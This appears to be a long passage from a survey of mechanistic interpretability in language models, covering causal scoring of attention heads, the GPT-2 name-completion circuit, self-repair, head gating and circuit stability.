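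The number of joint states also grows quickly with the number of neurons. Six neurons with eight bins each have 262,144 joint states, so the 10 million random samples that Marrow and colleagues used average about 38 per state. Their estimates of the full measure levelled off only in layers no more than six neurons wide. To keep the calculation feasible, they shrank the images of digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and left out half of the digits. A head with 64 output numbers and eight bins for each would have 8⁶⁴ joint states, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

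The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes a method that avoids bins by treating the network's output as if it contained Gaussian noise, with a spread based on the network's training errors. This method needs much less computation, but the number of bits then depends on the assumed noise. Simoes and colleagues give definitions only for variables with a finite number of values and leave practical estimation to future research.

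The problem is less serious than it looks, at least for the next token, because the model calculates a complete probability distribution for that token whatever output a researcher patches into a head. The researcher could patch in 1,000 outputs recorded on other texts, average the resulting distributions, and subtract the average entropy of the individual distributions from the entropy of this average. This estimates interventional mutual information without requiring bins for the head's output. The estimate tends to be slightly too low and cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, but this is unlikely to matter much for a head that affects a handful of names.

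Doing this for all 144 heads on 100 texts would take 14.4 million runs of the model, compared with 14,400 for a single ablation of each head on each text. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible. The difficulty returns in full if the effect of interest is a long passage or the activations of a later layer, because these have no short list of outcomes with known probabilities.

Rare settings also cause errors, and Schamberg and colleagues warn that such settings require a great deal of data. Someone who recorded the invented switch head on 20 prompts would have a 12% chance of never seeing it off and so giving it a score of 0 bits. An experimenter can force a head into a rare state as often as necessary, but must first know that the state exists, and needs ordinary texts to find out how often it occurs.

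### Interventions unlike anything the network meets

Marrow and colleagues chose independent noise in every neuron because it doesn't depend on a particular collection of texts, and they wanted to understand how networks respond to new inputs. But a network's response to states that never occur in ordinary use may have little to do with how it produces its usual answers.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives evidence of how large this mismatch could be. The study covered four language models with seven to nine billion parameters each. At any given point in a text, a model's output was sensitive to small changes in only a few of the several thousand directions in activation space. The effective number was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, and the directions varied with context. Most of the changes made by uniform noise would therefore have little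 effect on the rest of the network.

Larger changes cause a different problem. Shafran and Geva pushed activations along directions that represent particular concepts and had an AI judge rate the fluency of the resulting text. While the text remained fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Large increases for other tokens appeared only under stronger pushes that damaged fluency, most clearly in two of the four models. Including such pushes in a measure would mean crediting a component with effects it does not have when the model is working normally.

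Patching in outputs recorded on real texts avoids extreme values, but it can still create combinations that never occur. Ay and Polani give an example of how much this can matter. Two variables, X and Y, always have the same value. In one system, the output copies X, while in another it copies X when X and Y agree and is random otherwise. Since X and Y never disagree without intervention, nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching them. Yet if an experimenter sets X and Y independently, the information flow from X to the output is 1 bit in the first system and 0.311 bits in the second.

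This difference matters for a ranking used to predict what will happen after someone deletes or edits a component, but not for one used to explain the system's ordinary outputs. Weber's restriction to normal interventions would probably exclude the difference. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a 2026 forum post, adds that a precise intervention may still be invalid, because someone has to judge whether the change means what the experimenter thinks it does.

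### Woodward's terms in interpretability research

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a calculation of specificity, proportionality and stability, under those names and in Woodward's senses, for the heads, neurons or features of a language model. In related philosophical work, a chapter by Millière and Buckner recommends interventionist methods for understanding neural networks, and Williams and colleagues discuss how to divide networks into parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites Woodward's 2003 book when it defines the field's explanations as causal and mechanistic. These works use his theory of what causes are but don't use his later account of how causes differ in degree.

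Interpretability papers often report "specificity" and "stability", but usually with different meanings from the ones used here. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani use "specificity" to mean task selectivity, or whether a circuit serves one task and not others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses the word similarly for heads. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), "positional specificity" concerns the tokens at which patching has an effect, and "stability" means that similar heads emerged in five separate training runs. This compares five networks, whereas Woodward's stability concerns one causal relationship under different conditions.

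Shafran and Geva's paper is closer to Woodward in substance. For small changes, they show that the effect of pushing activations along a direction is approximately the product of three numbers:

effect on concept ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output in any way. Responsiveness is how easily words related to the concept can gain probability in the current text, which is hard when they are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment is how well the changes in the output match those words. In tests on 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Shafran and Geva conclude that causal influence is not an intrinsic property of a direction. In Woodward's terms, the causal relationship between a direction and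 the output is often unstable, and a single score for each direction would hide that instability.

At least one paper also directly compares a ranking in bits with a ranking by ablation, although the bits are not interventional. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five language models short records containing a website's name and numerical internet address, and asked them to copy one or the other. They then ranked the individual numbers, which they call neurons, in the outputs of selected heads. One ranking used the fall in the log-probability of the right answer's first token when they set a neuron to zero. The other sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and calculated how many bits of information the bin gave about whether the prompt asked for a website's details or for the answer to an arithmetic question.

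The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. In that model, a simple classifier using only this neuron could identify prompts about websites perfectly. In another model, the neuron with the largest ablation effect scored only 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the complete heads again scored 1. Some disagreement is expected because the bits measure what a neuron reveals about the prompt, while ablation measures its effect on the answer. Kadir and colleagues also suggest that several neurons may carry the same information, so the others compensate when one is missing, as in the invented pair where either head is enough.

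## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2: heads whose effect depends on other heads

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the smallest version of GPT-2 predicts that the next word is "Mary", as people usually do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this prediction to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which is probably the best-known circuit in any language model. Some of these heads matter only when others are missing, and two of them make the right answer less likely, so the circuit is a demanding test of the idea that a head is either in a circuit or out of it.

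Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They measured performance with logits, the numbers a model calculates for all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

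### Seven classes of heads

The circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sorted its heads into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
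| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, the researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They replaced each head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits directly but not through other heads. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. Three raised the margin (the name movers) and two lowered it (the negative name movers). The researchers then looked for heads that affected the name movers' attention, and then for heads that affected those heads.

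The four S-inhibition heads strongly influence the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with the ones they would have produced if Mary and John had swapped roles, the average margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" instead.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. One is faithfulness, which means that the circuit performs about as well as the whole model. To measure it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The margin fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

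A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin. If faithfulness were the only criterion, half of the full circuit's heads would be unnecessary.

The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should still perform about equally well. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original margin.

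A circuit is minimal if each of its heads makes a difference once some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed this test, each with an effect of at least 1% of the original margin. The effects ranged from 0.04 logits for two of the backup heads to 1.30 for a duplicate token head, but they can't be used to rank the heads because the researchers chose a different set of heads to remove for each test.

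A head can also pass the test regardless of the direction of its effect. Head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero) passed even though removing it, with the other two name movers already gone, raised the circuit's margin from 1.91 to 2.11.

A circuit's size also depends on how strict the test is. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 that is sufficient for the task. That set is three of the four S-inhibition heads at a threshold of 0.9, and grows to four heads at 0.95, at least among the 14 candidates considered. No single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so testing heads one at a time would reveal nothing close to a sufficient cause.

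### Heads that matter after damage

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads whose effects on the logits had been small now had large ones. The team called eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They describe the 2% cut-off as arbitrary.

Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues add that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

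Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model could underrate both the name movers, because other heads compensate for their loss, and the backups, because they do little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a better score of the same kind can't solve this problem. While the main heads are working, a backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same effect when ablated and the same response to small changes, so any score calculated only from these measurements must rank them equally.

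Gong and colleagues instead measure each head twice:

growth = effect of ablation without the name movers − effect of ablation with them.

In the invented network where either of two heads is enough, each head's growth is as large as it can be, because removing it matters only when the other is off. In GPT-2, this score ranked a randomly chosen one of the eight backups above a randomly chosen one of the other 133 candidates 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Some other heads were mixed in with the backups near the top of the list. On average across the eight backups, 56% of the heads from the top of the list down to that backup were backups, compared with 10% for the intact model's score.

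The result was specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads. This did similar damage, but the growth scores then identified the backups slightly less accurately than chance. The method therefore finds backups for heads a researcher has already singled out. Trying every group of three would be a lot of work.

### Heads that lower the right answer's score

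The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and make it less likely. With 11.10 already removed from the circuit, removing 10.7 raised the margin from 3.13 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads limit the model's confidence, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A ranking by size of effect would put the negative name movers near the name movers, although they have the opposite effect. Ablation can show the difference if the researcher keeps the sign of the effect, but mutual information doesn't show its direction. Suppose switching one head on raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.6 to 0.9, and switching another on lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. If each head is on half of the time, both have about 0.09 bits of interventional mutual information with whether the answer is "Mary".

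Even a head's signed score can change depending on which other heads are active. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the negative heads opposed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 began to support it. Head 10.7 belongs to the circuit in both conditions, but membership alone doesn't show which way it moves the answer.

### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

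They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For each layer they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer adds to the answer's logit, ignoring any influence through later layers, with the total effect, which is how much the logit changes when the rest of the network responds to the ablation. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, which could make the total effect larger.

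For the middle layers, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some layers of neurons lowered the top answer's logit less than before. Compensation followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from selected prompts to ordinary text. They ran several families of models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and measured

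self-repair = direct effect lost − actual fall in the logit.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads in every model family, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the original effect on another, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

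Part of the repair comes from the model rescaling the final vector to a standard size before calculating the logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others' usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output, because zero ablation can change the vector's length much more than the other methods do.

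They also found that the "backup" heads of the name circuit do copy names in other kinds of text, so "backup" describes their role on one task, not a permanent type. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair will seldom hide a circuit's most important heads, whose effects are far larger than the rest, but could put borderline heads on the wrong side of a cut-off. That seems right for ordinary text, but on the name task self-repair nearly hid the three name movers.

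### Backups or counterweights?

A component can appear to take over for an ablated head without doing anything new. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They treat an ablation as one point on a scale. At a dose of +1, a component has its original value. At −1, it has the value it would take on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measure how much a later component r contributes to the answer at each dose λ:

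contribution of r = own contribution + γλ.

If γ is negative, r acts as a counterweight, helping the answer less when the earlier signal is strong and more when it is weak. If γ is positive, r passes the signal on. A true backup, which switches on only after a failure, would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters each. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect. Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 had slopes that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The pattern held only between +1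 and −1, and the response levelled off beyond full reversal.

Another experiment is consistent with both explanations. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and measured how much each source contributed to the repair. Of the 0.97 logits restored, 0.32 came from known suppressing heads that now subtracted less, 0.51 from the net change in all the other heads and layers of neurons, and 0.14 from rescaling. The 0.51 could come from backups, unidentified counterweights or both.

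A slope would be more useful in a ranking than a single score, because it shows how a component's contribution changes with another component's signal. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a component's effect on the answer can be unstable but still depend on its background in a simple and stable way.

### Self-repair in larger and newer models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, which have the same training data but different sizes. In each one they removed heads that together contributed about 0.8 logits to the right name. They then repeated the test while holding certain later heads at the outputs they had before the damage, to prevent them from compensating. The table gives the results in logits for three of the models:

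| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held fixed | Fall with backups and suppressors held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing these heads slightly improved the margin, so they would seem useless in an ordinary ablation. In the largest, most of their lost contribution showed up as a smaller margin. One reason for the difference is that the small model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, so it can recover a lot when they suppress less, while those in the largest model subtract only about 0.2. Backup heads still matter in the 12-billion-parameter model, where holding them fixed increased the harm from ablation by about 0.30. Heads in two models can therefore contribute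 equally but get very different ablation scores.

Newer models also show redundancy between positions in the sentence. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports removing small sets of directions at the second "John", at the end of the sentence, or at both. Performance was scored on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of the two names. In five models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, removing one set left scores between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing both reduced them to 0.55 or less. In the smallest GPT-2, removing only the directions at the second "John" lowered the score to 0.52. Removing more directions at a single position was also enough in some of the other models, so the redundancy found depends on how many directions the experimenter removes.

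### Apple or Google?

The heads that oppose the right name in the store sentence can support the right answer in other prompts. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 prompts that contradict a fact it has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 prompts, the model favoured the word from the prompt ("Google") over the stored fact ("Apple").

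Ortu and colleagues then calculated how much each head contributed directly to the difference between the two logits. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 33% and 37% of all the support for the fact. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit rather than supplying the fact itself. The three name movers were among the heads that most strongly favoured "Google". Both groups have the opposite effect on the right answer from the one they have in the store sentence, because copying a word from the prompt gives the right answer there and the wrong one here.

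The size of the effect depends on the intervention. Ablating both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, and could not have reduced it by more than 4.13 points. Multiplying the heads' attention to the contradicting word by five raised the share to about 50%. Ranking the heads only by ablation would therefore miss most of the effect they can have.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that the effect of boosting these heads varied with the prompt. Among prompts where GPT-2 gave one of the two words, the boost raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46% when the prompt began with "Redefine", from 2% to 31% with "Review", and from 6% to 50% with "Validate". Turning the second sentence into a question raised the share to 50% without the boost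 and to 94% with it, although the model then gave neither word about a third of the time.

After the boost, facts won most often for only three categories of prompt: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Many of the vehicle and computer prompts name a product that includes the company's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", so the prompt already contains the answer. Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation among heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Switching off the head that most favoured the contradicting word, or boosting the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

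Some of these reversals depend on which effect is measured. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the word it attends to in both the store sentence and the iPhone prompt, but this opposes the right answer only in the store sentence. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to by calculating what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A ranking of heads by how strongly they copy would probably change less from task to task than a ranking by effect on the right answer.

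But it would not show whether a head attends to the right name in a particular text. For the name movers, that depends on the S-inhibition heads. A head's effect on an answer depends on the text, which other heads are working and what output replaces the head's own, so a score for that effect is incomplete unless all three are reported with it.

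## Causal head gating and retrained models: scores for every attention head

Wang and colleagues placed 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads in the name circuit. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed a method that scores every head in a model. For a given task, each head gets three scores between 0 and 1, one each for helping, interfering and making no difference. The method doesn't need matched pairs of sentences, so it also works for mathematics problems, which are too varied to fit one template.

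### A gate for each head

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. The researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train all the gates together to make the right answers in a set of examples as probable as possible. Helpful heads end up with gates near 1 and harmful ones with gates near 0.

The difficulty is a head that makes no difference. Nothing pushes its gate either way, so the gate could stop near 1 and make the head look useful. Nam and colleagues therefore continue from this first result with two separate fits. One adds a small reward for opening gates and gives the values G⁺, while the other adds a small reward for closing them and gives G⁻. A helpful head's gate stays open in both fits, a harmful head's gate stays closed in both, and an irrelevant head's gate goes wherever the reward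 pushes it. The scores are:

facilitation = G⁻

interference = 1 − G⁺

irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻).

(One passage of the paper swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in the last formula, which would give a completely irrelevant head a score of 0. The paper's summary table has the correct version.)

Suppose a head's gate settles at G⁺ = 0.9 in the opening fit and G⁻ = 0.2 in the closing fit. The head then scores 0.2 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.72 for irrelevance. The scores add up to 1 + G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), and the extra term is large only if the gate stays open when pushed to close and closes when pushed to open. This is rare, so a head rarely scores high for both facilitation and interference in the same pair of fits.

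In the closing fit, a gate stays open as long as the head's benefit outweighs the small reward for closing it, so facilitation doesn't measure the size of a head's effect. A head whose loss would ruin every answer and one whose loss would do modest harm could both score close to 1.

### Scores in four Llama models

Nam and colleagues scored four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with one to eight billion parameters, on syntax, commonsense and mathematics problems. For each model and task, they fitted the gates ten times from different random starts.

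They checked the scores by ablation. Starting with all the gates at G⁺, they went through the heads in order of each score and compared the log-probability of the right answer with heads switched on and off. Switching off the heads with the highest facilitation scores lowered the log-probability, switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until none were left. This supports the scores only when the other gates are at the values from the same fit, so it doesn't show that each head would have the same effect in the untouched model.

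In the table below, the first two rows cover all the models together, and the other two give the range across the four models.

| Share of heads | Syntax | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance of at least 0.5 | 63.0% | 64.6% | 39.0% |
| Facilitation of at least 0.5 | 25.6% | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Facilitation of at least 0.5 in at least one of ten fits | 68–73% | 57–75% | 74–81% |
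| Facilitation of at least 0.5 in all ten fits | 0.7–1.5% | 3.0–18.7% | 18.3–38.3% |

Mathematics uses more heads, and uses them more consistently. The highest figure for consistent facilitation, 38.3%, comes from the smallest model.

The four models had very similar distributions of scores, with an average correlation of 0.992. Similar proportions of heads had high or low scores in each model, but this doesn't show that particular heads in one model correspond to heads in another, and the smallest and largest models have different numbers of heads.

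### Heads that help in one fit and hinder in another

On the syntax task, about 70% of heads facilitate in at least one fit and about 1% in all ten. Nam and colleagues explain this by saying that several different sets of heads are each sufficient for the task. For example, in the invented network where either head A or head B is enough, the closing fit would keep one head and drop the other, depending on the random start. The kept head would score 1 for facilitation and the dropped head 1 for irrelevance, so over many fits each head would facilitate in some but not all.

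Some heads help in some fits and hinder in others. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in some syntax fit, and 57.2% had an interference score of at least 0.5. These shares add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of heads must have reached both thresholds. For the other three models, the same calculation gives minimums between 19% and 29%. Nam and colleagues conclude that heads don't have fixed roles, because whether a head helps can depend on which others are active. Self-repair in the name circuit also suggested this, but there the researchers first had to choose which heads to damage.

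Random variation in the fitting procedure could explain some of these changes. A direct test would be to take a head that helps in one fit, set the other gates to their values from a fit in which it hinders, and check whether its effect reverses.

A single fit is therefore a poor basis for a ranking. To compare their scores with patching results, Nam and colleagues used each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits. The heads that patching had identified scored clearly higher than the rest. The highest score is suitable for testing whether a head can take part in some working circuit, but the lowest would be more relevant to whether the model can do without the head.

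### Specificity, proportionality and stability in the gate scores

Facilitation doesn't measure specificity. In the invented two-head network, the switch head and the name head would both score close to 1, although the name head is far more specific. A gate changes how strongly a head contributes but not which name it carries, so gating can't measure fine-grained influence. The scores don't measure proportionality either, since one gate covers a head's entire output, including any part that makes no difference.

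The scores do partly capture stability. If a head facilitates in all ten fits, its contribution persists under several settings of the other heads. But the fitting procedure reached all these settings while optimizing performance. Each fit also averages over all the examples, so a head that is essential for one kind of problem and harmful for another could get an intermediate score or look irrelevant.

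A contrastive version of the method tests something closer to task selectivity. Nam and colleagues gave Meta's three-billion-parameter instruction-following model six tasks, such as finding a word's opposite, in two formats. In one, the model worked out the task from ten examples, and in the other it read an instruction. They fitted a set of gates on five tasks to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates meant to destroy instruction-following cut accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy from examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates meant to do the opposite cut accuracy from examples to 0%, but accuracy on instructions also fell to 21%. The two abilities therefore depend on partly different heads, and how well the gates can remove one ability without harming the other varies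 with the task.

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used gates to look for heads behind confident mistakes, and turned the graded scores back into categories with a cut-off of 0.5. Under their rule, a head whose gate opens in one fit and closes in the other is "interfering", whereas Nam and colleagues would call it irrelevant. Ren, Li and colleagues pool these two categories when choosing which heads to consider silencing, so the difference doesn't affect their choice, but it would seriously distort a ranking of harmful heads.

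### Three meanings of "stable"

Nam and colleagues' ten "random seeds" are ten fits of the gates to the same model. A seed is a number that starts a random process, and interpretability papers use "stability across seeds" for different processes. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the seed determines which example texts the researchers use. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, it determines the random deletions in a search for circuits. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features reappeared when the researchers refitted a sparse autoencoder with only 15 features, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. None of these tests involved retraining the model itself.

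Three kinds of stability are easy to confuse:

| Kind | What changes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Of the estimate | The sample of texts, the random start or the method of measurement | Whether another researcher would get the same score for this model |
| Across inputs | The text the model reads | Whether the component has the same effect from one text to another |
| Across trained models | The model, trained again from a new random start | Whether a corresponding component develops |

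Of the three kinds of stability, stability across inputs is the closest to Woodward's. Retraining replaces the component itself, so it counts as a change of background only for a general claim, such as "models of this design develop a head that copies names". A head that exists in only one model can still explain an answer that model gives.

An estimate of a head's average effect can be stable even if the effect itself is not. The head discussed earlier, whose ablation lowers the right word's probability by 0.80 on one text in twenty, has an average effect of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With 100 random texts, the standard error of the average is about 0.017, nearly half the average itself. With 10,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.0017, but the effect still varies as much from text to text.

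### Stability of the estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the effects used to find circuits vary between inputs. They patched each connection between components in the smallest GPT-2 and recorded its effect on one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. Variation of this size would be easy to average out, since using 100 inputs would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the average.

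The circuits themselves were less stable. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same dataset and used fast approximations of patching to find a circuit from each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged only 0.56 across three models and three tasks. The approximation adds noise, and because connections are included only if they score above a cut-off, a small change in score can add or remove a connection. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

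Part of the noise arises because the leading fast method, which changes the input from one text to another in small steps, treats each connection's activation as changing by the same amount at every step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used the actual changes instead, and circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

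The choice of method can affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared circuits made up of attention heads and layers of neurons. Two methods applied to the same task and model gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of these methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. Comparing two circuits therefore means little unless both were found with the same method.

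### Stability across inputs

Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for individual sentences in which GPT-2 had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentences fell into two groups according to their grammatical template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for such a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

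Méloux and colleagues found more agreement, with an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts for two other tasks. However, they compared circuits based on whole datasets, and averaging over many sentences can hide differences between them.

Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" is followed later by "A B C", and the model must output "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuit were also useful for the other bands, and in every model except the smallest, the connections common to most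 bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Three extractions from the same band also differed, so the search seems to pick one of many lists that work about equally well. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests did detect the difference. They varied only how common the tokens were, not the form of the task, so their result doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding about templates.

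Some apparent instability comes from dividing by a small number. A common test of a circuit divides its effect by the whole model's effect, which gives extreme results when the model's effect is small. If the model changes a probability by 0.02 and the circuit changes it by 0.06, the ratio is 3 instead of 1, although the two effects differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute the worst scores for individual texts largely to these small denominators.

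The overlap between circuits also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each example of a task. A median of 88.6% of a circuit's heads and layers of neurons also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits, compared with 3.9% for individual neurons.

### Matching heads across 1,210 trained models

Comparing separately trained models requires a way to match their heads. Head numbers don't identify matching heads, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Directions in activation space are not directly comparable either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features from two training runs match only after a rotation of one model's activation space.

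Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention weights, since these always refer to tokens in the text. For one prompt, a head's weights form a table with a row for each token. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of two heads' tables, which is 1 when they have the same proportions, and averaged it over 100 prompts. They then found the most similar head in the same layer of another model and averaged these best matches over all the other models:

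stability of head i = average over other models of [ highest similarity to any head j in the same layer ].

The retraining study covered 1,210 models, with 24 small designs trained 50 times each and two versions of the smallest GPT-2 trained five times each. In a typical eight-layer design, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper designs, the least stable layer was usually near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the stability scores only slightly.

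Heads in the middle layers were also the most distinctive, meaning that their attention weights least resembled those of other heads in the same layer. This may partly explain their low scores, because a distinctive head has fewer close matches in another model. If all the heads in a layer have similar weights, each will closely match some head in another model, even if it has no true counterpart there.

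The measure also gives higher scores for short prompts. A head that spreads its attention evenly and one that always attends to the previous token behave quite differently, but their similarity is √(Hₙ/n) for a prompt of n tokens, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have only a few tokens to attend to. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of this fall must come from the measure.

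Large weights may be another reason for instability. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with more than two layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Changing the training procedure gives better evidence. AdamW, a version of the standard Adam algorithm that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer designs and in all designs without neuron layers. It hardly affected how well the models predicted text.

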